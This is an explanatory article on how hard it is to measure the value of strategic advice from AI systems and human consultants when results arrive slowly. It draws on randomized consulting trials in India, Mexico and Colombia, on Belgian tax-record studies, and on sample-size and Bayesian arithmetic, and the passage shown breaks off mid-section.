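# Judging the real value of AI strategic advice when outcomes arrive slowly

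## What strategic advice is and why its value is hard to see

Strategic advice is advice on commitments that shape an organisation's results for years, such as whether to enter a new market or how much to spend on a technology that nobody buys yet. Boards and owners have long taken such advice from management consultants. They now also put these questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and can read a company's documents and write a plan within minutes.

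Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, give several reasons why strategic decisions are unusually difficult. The parts of a decision depend on one another, the stakes are high, and the commitments last several periods and can only partly be reversed. Feedback is late and noisy, and there is rarely a clear precedent. Late feedback and the lack of precedent also make good advice hard to recognise, sometimes even years later.

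### Value as a difference

The value of advice is the client's result with the advice minus the result the same client would have had without it. Nobody observes the second result, the counterfactual, directly. Suppose a retailer follows advice to close a third of its shops, and profit falls by 10%. Its accounts show the same fall whether the advice helped or hurt. If profit would otherwise have fallen by 30%, the advice saved a fifth of the retailer's original profit, but if profit would have held steady, the advice did damage.

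On this definition, advice that confirms a plan the client would have carried out anyway is worth nothing, however well the plan turns out, unless the advice makes the client act sooner or with more conviction. Without the advice, the client would still have done something, perhaps on its own judgement or another adviser's. The same answer from an AI system may therefore be worth a lot to a shop owner who has nobody to ask and nothing to a company with a capable planning staff. In *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, makes a similar comparison when he frames the near-term question as whether people with AI do better strategy than people without it.

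### From recommendation to result

Advice has an effect only if the client adopts it and people carry it out. By the time a result appears, many other things have happened to the business.

People often turn down help, even when it is free. The best numbers come from business training for small firms in developing countries, which is similar to consulting but has been tested much more often. *What are we learning from business training and entrepreneurship evaluations* (McKenzie and Woodruff, 2013) found that only about 65% of people offered a free course took it up. When a board rejects advice, the accounts don't show whether the advice was good or bad, so the adviser's reputation survives bad advice that the board quietly drops.

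Results also depend on how well advice is carried out. Most of the training programmes got owners to use some of what they were taught, but the use of a given practice typically rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. A sound plan can fail because managers are distracted, and an able operations team can make a poor plan succeed by changing it along the way. People then remember the plan as having worked.

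Even the final result is hard to measure. In one of the trials in the review, about a third of the clients gave no profit figures. Training that includes bookkeeping may change the profit an owner reports without changing the true profit. Differences in survival can also distort the comparison. A trial in rural Pakistan found some evidence that training kept male-owned businesses from closing. If the extra survivors are weak firms, they lower the trained group's average profit and can make the programme look harmful.

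### Delay

A new factory or research programme can take many years to show a return. The client has to decide long before then whether to keep listening to the adviser, so it uses what is available, such as first-quarter sales, an expert's opinion of the plan, or its own satisfaction rating, which may not match the results. Each of these is a proxy, something measured early that stands in for the later result the client cares about.

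Early results can mislead badly. In one trial that McKenzie and Woodruff describe, training raised business ownership among women outside the labour force by 9 percentage points within four months, but by the sixteenth month the untrained women had caught up. A study that ended at four months would have reported a lasting success, and eight of the thirteen studies whose timing they compare measured no outcomes beyond one year. Early results can also understate a benefit, because some changes, such as better accounts, may take years to increase profit.

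Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. If a client pays its adviser according to first-year savings, the adviser will recommend cuts that produce them, including some to maintenance and research that the firm will need later. Developers who train an AI system to raise a score run the same risk. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, describes finding objectives that resist such gaming as a central challenge in automating strategy.

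Slow outcomes are an especially awkward problem for judging AI advisers because the models change before the results are known. Allen and McDonald warn that findings about one model may not hold for its successors. If advice could be judged only after five years, few people would still be using the model that gave it.

### Noise, with a worked example

According to *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), competitive advantage comes from either luck or foresight, and a firm controls only the foresight. The client sees only their combined effect, so luck can largely hide a useful adviser's contribution, as some arithmetic shows.

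If the natural logarithm of profit has a standard deviation of 1 across a population of firms, a firm one standard deviation above the typical firm earns about 2.7 times as much. Logarithms turn percentage gains into additions, but they exist only for firms that make a profit, so a real study would have to treat loss-makers separately. Advice that raises profit by 5%, or about 0.05 on the logarithmic scale, would bring a respectable return. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for "business training doesn't work"*, reckons that a gain of 4 to 5% from a short course would compare well with what small firms get from schooling or capital.

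How many firms would a study need in order to detect it? Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size:

n per group = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the gain that the study should be able to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level: if the advice is worthless, the study still has a 5% chance of reporting an effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. With σ = 1 and δ = 0.05:

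n per group = 2 × 1 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 6,300

So the study needs about 6,300 firms with the advice and 6,300 without it. That number depends heavily on the size of the gain, because δ is squared in the formula. For a 25% gain, about 315 firms in each group would be enough.

Researchers can reduce the number of firms they need by adjusting for each firm's profit before the advice. If that profit has a correlation of ρ with profit afterwards, the adjustment multiplies the required sample by (1 − ρ²). A correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.51, which lowers the requirement to about 3,200 firms per group. But 0.7 is probably too high for small businesses. McKenzie and Woodruff cite correlations between 0.3 and 0.5 for them, though they expect higher ones in larger firms. At 0.5, the requirement is about 4,700 per group. Delay also makes the adjustment less effective. In 20 medical trials, Walters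 and colleagues found that the correlation between the earlier and later measurements fell as the time between them increased.

All these figures hold only if every firm in the advised group follows the advice. If only half do, the average gain across the group halves and the study needs four times as many firms, according to J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide for field experimenters. At the training courses' 65% take-up, the number of firms needed per group rises from 3,200 to about 7,600.

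A single client is in a much worse position. If we keep the generous correlation of 0.7 and assume no general growth, the change in a firm's log profit between the two dates has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.7), or about 0.77, so ordinary luck will often halve or double a firm's profit. A client who calls the adviser good if profit went up would approve of a worthless adviser 50% of the time and of one who adds 5% to profit about 53% of the time.

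Comparing the client with a similar firm that took no advice hardly helps. A World Bank shorthand puts the smallest effect that a comparison can reliably detect at 2.8σ√(1/N₁ + 1/N₂), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of firms on each side. With one firm on each side, a σ of about 1 for log profit, and no adjustment for earlier profit, that effect is about 4 on the logarithmic scale. The adviser would have to multiply the client's profit by about fifty before anyone could reliably distinguish skill from luck using this comparison.

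Even an adviser's whole client list is often too small a sample to show the value of the advice. A comparison of twenty clients with a very large group of non-clients, adjusted for earlier profit, would detect only gains of roughly 55% or more. An AI system that advises thousands of firms could in principle provide the large sample that a human consultant cannot, if someone records the results and has a fair comparison group.

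Small samples have already misled people about the value of business training. Of the 13 randomized experiments that McKenzie and Woodruff reviewed in 2013, only one found a statistically significant effect on profit, and many readers concluded that training does not work. When McKenzie later pooled the older and newer trials, the average effect was a 10.1% rise in profit, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.1% to 16.1%. A more recent update in VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs* gives 10.7%. Most of the individual studies had too few firms to detect an effect of that size. A disappointing result from one small study of an adviser, human or AI, is therefore weak evidence that the advice was useless.

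### Who asks for advice

More data alone would not show how much advice is worth, because firms do not seek advice at random. Some hire an adviser after a terrible year, and a better year usually follows a terrible one whoever is advising. Others hire because they are already growing and have money to spend. In both cases, the advice looks better than it is. When a firm asks for help halfway through a long decline, even excellent advice can look like the cause of the trouble.

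Csaszar and colleagues illustrate the problem with discount coupons at the delivery company DoorDash. An analyst might notice that coupons and purchases are correlated and recommend giving out many more coupons. Closer analysis would show that the coupons cause only some customers to buy, so a narrowly targeted campaign is enough. Similarly, a consultancy's list of thriving clients doesn't show that its advice caused their success.

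A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the advice at random. With enough firms, the two groups start out similar on average in size, ambition and prospects, so researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the advice. Such trials have shown that consulting can raise firms' productivity. But they measure an average effect, so no single client learns how it would have done without the advice. The firms that agree to take part may also differ from the rest. McKenzie and Woodruff mention two studies in which the people least interested in training seemed to have the most to gain from it.

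When researchers can't randomize, they often use a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change among clients with the change among similar non-clients over the same period. If clients' profits rose by 12% and those of comparable firms by 8%, the estimated effect of the advice is 4 percentage points. This method removes the effects of fixed differences between the groups and of shocks that hit both equally, such as a recession. It assumes that, without the advice, clients' profits would have followed the same path as those of the other firms. That assumption fails if, for example, a new chief executive brings in both fresh capital and a new adviser, because the estimate then includes the effect of the capital.

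### Decisions that happen once

It is hard to separate good strategic advice from luck because companies rarely face the same decision twice. A weather forecaster makes a prediction every day and soon has a record long enough for luck to average out. A company may enter the Indian market only once, and it cannot see what would have happened if it had stayed out. Its next big decision will probably concern something else, under other managers and in a different economy.

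Pooling decisions across companies gives researchers more cases, but it treats rather different choices as examples of the same thing. The broader the category, the more cases it includes and the less the average result applies to the next client. If a board turns a strategy down, as Csaszar and colleagues note, its results may never materialise, so an adviser who talked a client out of a disaster has no outcome to show that the advice was good.

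### Why the question matters now

These measurement problems may affect where firms use AI. In the special issue of *Strategy Science*, Csaszar and colleagues argue that AI will enter strategy where its performance is most measurable, which need not be where the reasoning is deepest. They separate the depth of reasoning a strategic task demands from the discretion managers give to AI. The reasoning ranges from extending a sales trend to inventing a new kind of business, as Sam Walton did with Walmart. The discretion ranges from summarising information to making major commitments such as mergers.

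They cite algorithmic trading as a precedent. Once a verified measure showed that machines performed better, competition quickly pushed trading decisions towards them. They expect the pace of this shift elsewhere to depend on whether people can score decisions repeatedly, contain errors, state the goal without inviting gaming, and hold someone responsible. Adjusting prices in response to a rival meets these conditions fairly well, but entering a market meets most of them poorly.

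If this is right, whoever chooses the measure helps decide how much authority AI receives. A board that relies on a persuasive but poor proxy for the value of advice could hand large decisions to AI and not discover the error for years.

Some people doubt that better measurement would settle the matter. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argues that AI cannot do strategy because it learns from the past, whereas strategy depends on causal theories about the future. He suggests that an LLM trained on the scientific texts available in 1633 would have told its users that Galileo was wrong. Csaszar answers that humans also have only past experience to learn from, and that a machine doesn't need to think like a person to get better results. The definition of value is compatible with either view, because it concerns what happens to the client, not how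 the adviser reasoned. Felin's objection still matters for the evidence, because the more novel a strategy is, the fewer past cases there are to judge it against.

Csaszar proposes making strategy verifiable through prediction tasks, expert comparisons of AI and human plans, and tests of abilities such as causal inference. These are all proxies in the sense above. In the meantime, he would use AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. Most of what strategic advisers do falls into the second category.

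## Randomized trials of consulting

Economists have run randomized trials of management consulting in India, Mexico and Colombia and followed the firms for five to ten years. These trials give some of the best evidence on whether advice changes a company's results. Because the researchers measured the firms several times, the trials also show how much an evaluation of a consultant depends on when it is done.

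### Who received what

*Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reports a randomized trial that gave free consulting to plants of large Indian textile firms. The trial began in 2008 with 17 family-owned firms near Mumbai, which averaged about 270 employees each and had 28 plants between them. An international consultancy spent a month in every plant in the experiment, including the control plants, and recommended changes from a list of 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects and servicing looms before they break down. In the advised plants, which were chosen at random, the consultants stayed four more months to help managers make the changes. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, this cost $75,000 per advised plant and $20,000 per control plant at discounted rates. The full service would have cost around $250,000 on the open market.

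The Mexican trial had far more firms, but much smaller ones. Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018), in *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, studied 432 businesses in the state of Puebla with an average of 14 employees. They offered 150 of them, chosen at random, a local consultant for four hours a week over a year. The full price was $11,856 per firm, of which the state government paid between 70 and 90%. Only 80 firms accepted, and they were already more productive than the 70 that declined. The researchers therefore compared all 150 with the 282 control firms. This keeps the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect, since almost half of the firms offered consulting received none.

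In Colombia, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie compared individual and group consulting in *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*. They sorted 159 auto parts makers, with an average of 59 employees, into sets of three with similar size, location, productivity and management. They then randomly assigned one firm in each set to individual consulting, one to group consulting and one to the control group. Consultants from the National Productivity Center, a Colombian non-profit, first spent two weeks diagnosing problems at each of the 159 firms and left it with an improvement plan. Firms in the individual arm then received 500 hours of on-site consulting, which cost $28,950 per firm. In the group arm, three to eight firms met the consultants together, often in hotel meeting rooms. Each firm received 408 hours of group consulting, which cost about $10,500 per firm. The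 government paid for both kinds of consulting.

The two arms also differed in timing. A funding delay pushed the group sessions back to September 2015, more than a year after the individual consulting began, and some firms lost interest. In the group arm, 36 of the 53 firms completed the programme, compared with 46 of 53 in the individual arm.

In both India and Colombia, the control firms also received a diagnosis and recommendations. These trials therefore measure the value of helping a firm act on advice, beyond the value of the advice itself. The Indian control plants responded to their recommendations by increasing their use of the 38 practices by 12 percentage points, compared with about 38 points in the plants that also got help with implementation. An AI system that writes a plan and leaves the client to carry it out offers something closer to what the control plants got.

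### The first year

An evaluator who visited the Indian plants after a year would have judged the consulting a clear success, because productivity had risen by 17% relative to the control plants. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* adds that output rose by 9.4% and that the researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 per plant per year. That would repay even the market price of the consulting within the year, although the researchers calculated the profit from changes in quality, stock and output rather than taking it from the firms' accounts.

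In Mexico the first-year results were much less clear. Productivity, meaning sales relative to staff and assets, and return on assets both rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but neither gain was quite significant at the 5% level. The gain in profit depended on how the researchers handled extreme values, and only 265 of the 432 firms supplied the figures needed to calculate it. Sales and employment showed no detectable change. The state had set up the programme partly to create jobs, so a one-year evaluation would have counted against it. The programme was meant to last two years, but government funding problems ended it after one, before anyone had seen results.

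The first results from Colombia covered how firms were run, and results on profits came later. The researchers used a management practices score, which measured how many of 141 standard practices a firm used. One year after the consulting, firms that received either kind scored 8 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group, which scored 56%. The two kinds of consulting largely improved the same practices. On this evidence, a government would have bought the group version, which cost about a third as much.

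There is reason to be careful with the score, however, because the National Productivity Center both gave the advice and collected the scores, although an outside research organisation oversaw the work. Two other management questionnaires, which covered only 70 and 95 of the firms, showed smaller gains that were not statistically significant.

### Three to five years

By 2018 the Colombian researchers could use government records, which don't depend on a firm's goodwill towards the programme. Iacovone and colleagues found that group consulting raised sales by 28 to 33%. The estimated rise in profits ranged from 5 to 26%, depending on the method. The average gain was $273,000 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from $17,400 to $528,000. Even the bottom of that range would have repaid the cost of the group sessions within a year. The estimated gain in sales from individual consulting was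 5 to 13% and not statistically significant.

The Colombian government had expected the opposite. In June 2014 the researchers asked 15 policymakers to predict the results. On average, the policymakers expected individual consulting to raise productivity by 16.3% and group consulting by 7.3%.

The best-known result from Mexico comes from social security records for 2010 to 2014, which Bruhn and colleagues used to estimate that the offer of consulting had raised employment by 57%, or nearly six workers per firm. The estimate suggests that the one-year survey missed most of the benefit, but it is weaker than it first appears. Only about 57% of the firms appeared in the records, and the social security institute released only group averages and standard deviations to protect confidentiality. The regression therefore rests on 14 numbers, one for each group in each of seven years. The gap in employment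 between the two groups was not statistically significant in any single year. Nearly a third of the estimated gain arises because the treated firms in the records started out smaller. Some of the rest may reflect firms registering workers they already employed.

A single firm could also account for the gap in employment. In 2013 the treated firms averaged 16.7 employees and the control firms 10.0. The standard deviation among the treated firms had grown from about 12 in 2006 to 90, while in the control group it had stayed close to 20. One firm with roughly 850 employees, among the 89 treated firms in the records, would explain nearly all of the treated group's spread and add more than nine workers to its average, which is more than the whole gap. The figures are therefore compatible with one firm growing very large and the rest not growing at all. Bruhn and colleagues note that outliers may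 have affected their similar estimate for wages and that they have no firm-level data to check this.

If one firm did grow that much because of its consultant, the programme was still a bargain. Most of the value of strategic advice may well come from a few such cases. But a firm can also grow for reasons unrelated to its consultant, and a trial can't average out luck when a single firm accounts for most of the result.

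### After a decade

Consultants disagree about how long their work lasts. In *Do Management Interventions Last?*, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) report that people at one leading consultancy generally assumed about three years. They returned to the 17 Indian firms in 2017, nine years after the trial began, to see how long the changes had lasted.

The advised plants used about 25% of the 38 practices before the trial, 60% in 2011 and 46% in 2017. The control plants' use also fell between 2011 and 2017, from 40% to 32%. After the researchers adjusted for starting scores, the gap between the groups was still roughly 20 percentage points. The practices had also spread to other plants in the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms in the study.

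The practices that lasted were mostly those with an immediate effect on quality or stock. At least ten plants had started to record defects by type, clear out old stock systematically and do preventive maintenance, and none of them had stopped. Plants were more likely to give up wall displays of written procedures and daily meetings about quality defects. In the advised plants, more than half of the abandoned practices were dropped when a new plant manager arrived. Others were dropped because the directors had less time or decided a practice wasn't worth the trouble, so some of the decline may reflect good judgement by the client.

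The evidence on performance is less direct. Bloom and colleagues couldn't afford to collect profit figures again, so they counted looms and workers. By 2017, the advised firms had 51% more looms per worker than the control group, and the researchers inferred that their labour productivity was about 35% higher. They based this estimate on the relationship between looms and output in a 2011 survey of 113 textile firms, so it would be wrong if that relationship had since changed.

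The long-run data from Colombia are much better. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) uses payroll, customs and manufacturing records to follow the same firms for up to ten years. The manufacturing survey covers 120 of the 159 firms. In 2021–22, annual sales in the group arm were 55% higher than they would otherwise have been, and profits were 48% higher. The paper puts the gain in profit at $475,000 per firm per year. McKenzie's summary for the World Bank, *The large and sustained impacts of Group Consulting on firm performance and jobs*, gives the same percentage but a lower amount, $382,000, though both amounts are many times the cost of the programme.

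The estimated gains from individual consulting were 29% in sales and 27% in profits, but neither was statistically significant. The difference between individual and group consulting wasn't significant either, so the two may have had equal effects on sales, profits and employment.

The estimates changed as follows, in millions of pesos per firm per year (a million pesos is about $420 at the paper's exchange rate), with standard errors in brackets. An estimate must be at least about twice its standard error to be significant at the 5% level.

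| Period | Group: sales | Group: profits | Individual: sales | Individual: profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the programme, to 2018 | 1,582 (662) | 646 (282) | 314 (611) | −58 (257) |
| 2019–20 | 1,944 (953) | 677 (436) | 514 (1,021) | 130 (459) |
| 2021–22 | 2,866 (1,413) | 1,127 (636) | 1,643 (1,488) | 654 (637) |

An evaluator who stopped after one year would have found that group and individual consulting improved management equally. After about three years, the evaluator would have seen higher profits from group consulting but not from individual consulting, and would probably have advised the government to drop the individual version. By the last period, the estimated effect of individual consulting on profits was more than half that of group consulting, and it was no longer clear that group consulting raised profits more.

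Between the first period and the last, the estimated effect of group consulting on sales rose by about 80%, but its standard error more than doubled as the firms grew further apart in size. The evidence that group consulting raised sales at all was therefore slightly weaker in 2022 than in 2018, and the gain in profits was no longer significant at the 5% level. The true effect may not have grown, because a constant effect also fits the data. Waiting ten years to judge strategic advice would probably run into the same problem, because the effects of luck on a firm build up along with the benefits of the advice.

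### Averages and survivors

The 48% rise is in average profits, a measure that gives large firms the most weight and counts closed firms as earning nothing. Among firms that survived and made a profit, the average proportional gain was about 2%, with a confidence interval from roughly −37% to +65%, so a typical client had no good reason to expect profits to rise by half.

The two consulting arms differ most clearly in survival. In September 2024, 47 of the 53 firms in the group arm still reported employees, compared with 40 in the control group and 36 in the individual arm. The difference between the two consulting arms is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the group arm's advantage over the control group is less certain (p = 0.074). Among surviving firms, the estimated gain in sales was almost identical in the two consulting arms, at 2,759 million pesos for group consulting and 2,751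 million for individual consulting.

The similar results among surviving firms don't show that the two kinds of consulting work equally well for any firm that stays open, because group consulting may have kept weak firms alive that pulled down the average among its survivors. Among the worst-managed quarter of firms in each arm, fewer than two-thirds survived in the control group, compared with 92% in the group arm, although each of these quarters contains only about 13 firms.

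Management practices and exporting offer some clues to why group consulting might have done more. In government surveys from 2018 and 2020, the group arm still used more of the listed management practices than the control group, by 6 percentage points, while the individual arm was less than one point ahead. By 2021–22, the group arm was also 23.5 points more likely to export, according to the manufacturing survey, while individual consulting had no visible effect. Exporting is the other outcome on which the two arms differ significantly. Customs records, which leave out exports through intermediaries, show a smaller effect of group consulting that isn't significant.

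The researchers also commissioned case studies of nine firms. Managers said they had learned from seeing how other companies handled the same problems, and five of the six firms from the group arm were still in touch with other members. However, the researchers chose firms that had grown and were exporting. These cases help explain how consulting could lead to growth, but they leave out firms that heard the same advice and failed.

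Long follow-ups like this one are rare. McKenzie explains in the World Bank summary that small firms become less willing to answer surveys over time, that project budgets usually end with the first evaluation, and that researchers doubt whether journals will want a second paper on the same outcomes. Colombia's government records solved the survey problem, and a foundation paid for the work.

### Using prior beliefs

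When a trial leaves a wide margin of error, what people believed beforehand has a large influence on what they conclude. Bayesian statistics makes that influence explicit. The evaluator first writes down a prior, which consists of an expected effect and a measure of how uncertain that expectation is. The evaluator then combines the prior with the trial's estimate and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. If both follow a normal distribution, the formula is:

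combined estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the expected effect, s is the standard deviation of the prior, x is the trial's estimate and e is its standard error.

The Colombian policymakers expected group consulting to raise employment by 3.3%, so m is about 0.033 on the logarithmic scale. After three years, the manufacturing survey gave an estimate of 0.227, or about 25%, with a standard error of 0.097. Taken alone, the trial is compatible with any rise between about 4 and 52%. If the policymakers' uncertainty had a standard deviation of 0.10, the prior and the trial would receive almost equal weight, and the combined estimate would be a rise of about 14%, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 31%. If they had been much more certain, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the combined estimate would be only 5%.

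Two reasonable people can look at the same trial and disagree about whether to pay for the programme. Writing down their priors shows how much of the disagreement comes from the data, but doesn't settle it.

In *Bayesian Impact Evaluation with Informative Priors* (2025), Leonardo Iacovone, David McKenzie and Rachael Meager applied this method, using experts' prior beliefs, to a second Colombian programme, which provided consulting meant to raise productivity and exports. The results were much weaker than in the auto parts trial, and the researchers describe the effects as null or negative. A forecast for this programme based on the auto parts trial would have been too optimistic.

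Experts' priors are not always reliable either. Before the 2017 visit to the Indian plants, seven members of the research and consulting teams each predicted how many practices would have survived. Their average predictions were too low for every type of plant, even though they knew these firms better than almost anyone. In Colombia, the policymakers expected individual consulting to raise productivity more than group consulting. The trial's estimates were higher for group consulting, although the difference was not statistically significant. A prior should therefore be wide enough for the trial to overturn it, particularly when the person who supplies it also sells the advice.

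### How much of the advice was strategic

Most of the advice in these trials was about running the existing business better. The Indian consultants worked on quality, stock, maintenance and staff, and none of their 38 practices concerned which markets to enter. Iacovone and colleagues observed that the Colombian consultants might suggest considering new products or foreign markets, but seldom told a firm to try exporting a particular product to a particular country.

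Some of the advice did concern strategy. In six of eight Mexican case studies, the consultant helped the owner define the purpose and goals of the business, and two of the eight firms worked on where to sell and from how many sites. In Colombia, a maker of rubber parts said the consulting had helped it think through its strategy against cheap Chinese imports. The firm concentrated on parts for specific car models, where it could compete on quality, and later sold them in Ecuador and Central America, where people drive similar cars. The trials cannot separate the value of such decisions from the value of better bookkeeping, because each firm received a bundle of advice and the researchers randomized only the bundle as a whole.

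Strategic choices can also look like failures on a standard measure. Colombian firms that received individual consulting became less likely to introduce new products. The consultants had advised many firms to concentrate on their best products, so the drop may mean that the firms followed this advice. An evaluator who used innovation as a sign of success would have counted the drop against the consultants.

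The firms had a lot of room for improvement. On an international management survey, the Colombian auto parts makers scored an average of 2.38, compared with 3.32 for American firms. Before the trial, the consultants judged that owners had wrongly dismissed useful practices as unprofitable in 58% of the cases they examined. A consultant can help a firm like that a great deal with knowledge that is standard elsewhere. A well-managed company deciding whether to build a factory needs a different kind of help, and these trials are weak evidence about whether consultants can provide it.

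The Indian and Colombian firms paid nothing and the Mexican firms paid a fraction of the cost, so the results include firms that would never have hired a consultant at full price. All the firms had also agreed to take part, and those in Mexico and Colombia had applied. Even among small firms, consulting doesn't always help. Bruhn and colleagues cite a trial by Karlan and others in which one-on-one consulting for very small businesses had negative effects at first and none in the long run.

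With so few firms, a single event can also change the result. One of the 17 Indian firms, a member of the advised group, was closing during the 2017 visit because its owner had died and his widow had decided to sell. Its plant stood on land that was worth more as housing. Such events would average out among thousands of firms, but a trial that large would be expensive. The Colombian trial cost about $2.4 million to deliver with 53 firms in each arm, and a trial of strategic advice to large corporations would cost far more per client. Large corporations buy much of the world's strategy consulting, and what is known about how consulting affects them comes mostly from business records.

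## Business records of firms that hire consultants

Large companies rarely let researchers randomly assign them a consultant, so evidence about them has to come from records kept for other purposes. Such records are scarce because consultancies keep their client lists confidential and clients seldom announce whom they have hired. The most complete data come from Belgium, where firms must tell the tax authority how much they sell to each business customer.

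### Belgian tax records

Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *What Does Consulting Do?*, used Belgian value-added tax (VAT) returns from 2002 to 2023 to identify who paid for strategy advice. They traced the ten largest specialist strategy and management consultancies in Belgium to 42 VAT numbers, which let them see how much each Belgian client paid these firms every year. They left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work.

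Only 918 of about 287,000 firms ever bought from the ten consultancies. The median client had about 90 full-time employees, compared with two or three for the median non-client. Very profitable and very unprofitable firms were more likely to hire consultants than firms in between. The median client paid €328,000 in a year, about 1% of its payroll. More than 70% of engagements ended within a year.

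To set a clear starting date for measuring effects, the researchers defined a consulting event as a year in which a firm spent at least €50,000 on the ten consultancies and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They used only each firm's first event, and only firms with at least ten employees and accounts for the four years on either side. That left 296 clients in the main analysis, with median revenue of about €129 million. Their spending on consulting rose by an average of about €638,000 in the year of the event, and a year later fewer than 40% of them were still buying consulting.

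These clients are much more like the usual buyers of strategy consulting than the firms in the Indian, Mexican and Colombian trials are. However, an invoice shows only what a firm paid, not whether the consultants recommended a new market or a cheaper supplier, or whether the client took the advice.

### A custom-built comparison group

Firms that hired consultants had already been growing faster than others, so a comparison with ordinary non-clients would have flattered the consultants. Bijnens and colleagues dealt with this by using a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. For each event year and broad sector, an algorithm gives every non-client a weight, so that the weighted average of the non-clients moves in parallel with the clients before the event:

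Σ ωᵢYᵢₜ = Ȳₜ + c, for each year t before the event

Here Yᵢₜ is the outcome for non-client i in year t, such as the logarithm of its output per worker, and ωᵢ is its weight. Ȳₜ is the clients' average and c is a constant gap. Suppose clients' productivity had been growing by 3% a year, while some non-clients grew by 5% and others by 1%. Equal weights on the two groups of non-clients would reproduce the clients' 3%. Only the growth has to match, so the levels may differ.

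The rest is an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison between the clients and the weighted non-clients, covering the year of the event and the next four years.

### What happened to the clients

The table shows the main estimates, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. It also shows what two groups of experts predicted when the researchers surveyed them in June and July 2025.

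| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Academics' forecast | Consultants' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% | 0.1 to 7.1% | not asked | not asked |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% | 1.1 to 10.5% | +3.5% | +10% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.6% | −1.9 to 3.1% | +2.2% | +13% |
| Revenue | +1.3% | −5.8 to 8.4% | +4.6% | +15% |
| Employment | −2.4% | −6.9 to 2.1% | −1% | just under +1% |
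| Average wage | +2.7% | 1.5 to 3.9% | +0.5% | +2.4% |

The main result is a 3.6% rise in labour productivity, measured as value added per worker. Value added is the value a firm adds to the goods and services it buys. The interval around this estimate almost includes zero. The rise in wages is smaller but much more certain.

Total factor productivity compares output with everything a firm uses, including machines and purchased services as well as workers. The average effect on total factor productivity was close to zero. Output per worker can rise because a firm makes better use of what it has, but also because it buys more equipment or services for each worker. Clients started to buy more services, even excluding the consultants' fees, so part of the 3.6% rise in output per worker may come from a different mix of inputs.

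The study found no clear change in clients' profitability. Operating profit as a share of revenue dipped slightly at first and then recovered, with an average effect of −0.7 percentage points and a standard error of 0.5. For a client with revenue of €129 million, the 95% interval runs from a fall in profit of about €2.2 million a year to a rise of about €0.4 million. The average client spent roughly €280,000 a year extra on consultants over the five years, so the study could easily have missed a change in profit as large as the fee. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to settle whether the advice paid for itself. Bijnens and colleagues chose not to calculate a return on investment.

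The 17% productivity gain in the Indian trial was several times larger. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that big firms in a rich country already use most of the standard practices that helped the Indian plants, though they call this speculative because the methods differ. Their own sample offers some support, since gains were larger among clients that started out smaller, less productive or less profitable. Among the largest clients, the estimated effect on revenue was negative. Because weak firms often recover without help, the researchers also sorted the firms by their position four years before the event and split the non-clients the same way. The results were very similar.

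### Growing gains and the problem of selection

The productivity gains grew over the years after firms hired consultants, even though most of the consultants had left within a year. Bijnens and colleagues suggest that the gains took time because reorganising a firm takes money and attention at first, and people need time to get good at new ways of working. The consultants' fees also count as an input in the first year, which may be why total factor productivity dipped before it recovered. If this is right, a client that judged the advice after twelve months would have undervalued it.

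But we would also expect the gap to widen over time if the clients were already changing in ways that other firms were not. If a new chief executive hires consultants while starting to modernise the firm, the method includes all the gains from modernisation in its estimate of the consultants' effect, and those gains may grow a little each year.

Researchers normally check for this kind of selection by asking whether the two groups were on parallel paths beforehand. That check is useless here because the algorithm chose the weights to make the paths parallel. When the researchers left some of the earlier years out of the matching, they found signs that clients had been changing in unusual ways before hiring consultants. The researchers say their estimates probably mix the effects of consulting with those of selection.

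A better comparison group would be firms that wanted a consultant but couldn't get one for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Half of the surveyed consultants gave a conflict of interest, such as existing work for a competitor, as a reason for turning clients away, but nobody has systematic records of the firms they turned away.

The analysis also includes only firms that survived for four years after the event. It would leave out a client that followed bad advice into bankruptcy, as well as one that sold itself at a good price on its consultants' recommendation. A separate, cruder calculation suggested that clients were more likely to survive than non-clients, but selection could explain that too. Survival was one of the few outcomes on which the two kinds of consulting clearly differed in the Colombian trial, so the lack of stronger evidence about it is an important gap in the Belgian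 research.

### Three accounts of what consultants do

Bijnens and colleagues compare their results with three accounts of consulting. Each could be true of a different project, or all three could even be true of the same one.

On the knowledge account, consultants bring methods the client lacks, so productivity should rise and the firm should show signs of reorganisation. The results give this account moderate support, since output per worker rose, dismissals increased a little and the firms changed what they bought. But the effect on total factor productivity was near zero, which counts against a strong version of the account unless weaker firms made real gains that don't show up in the average.

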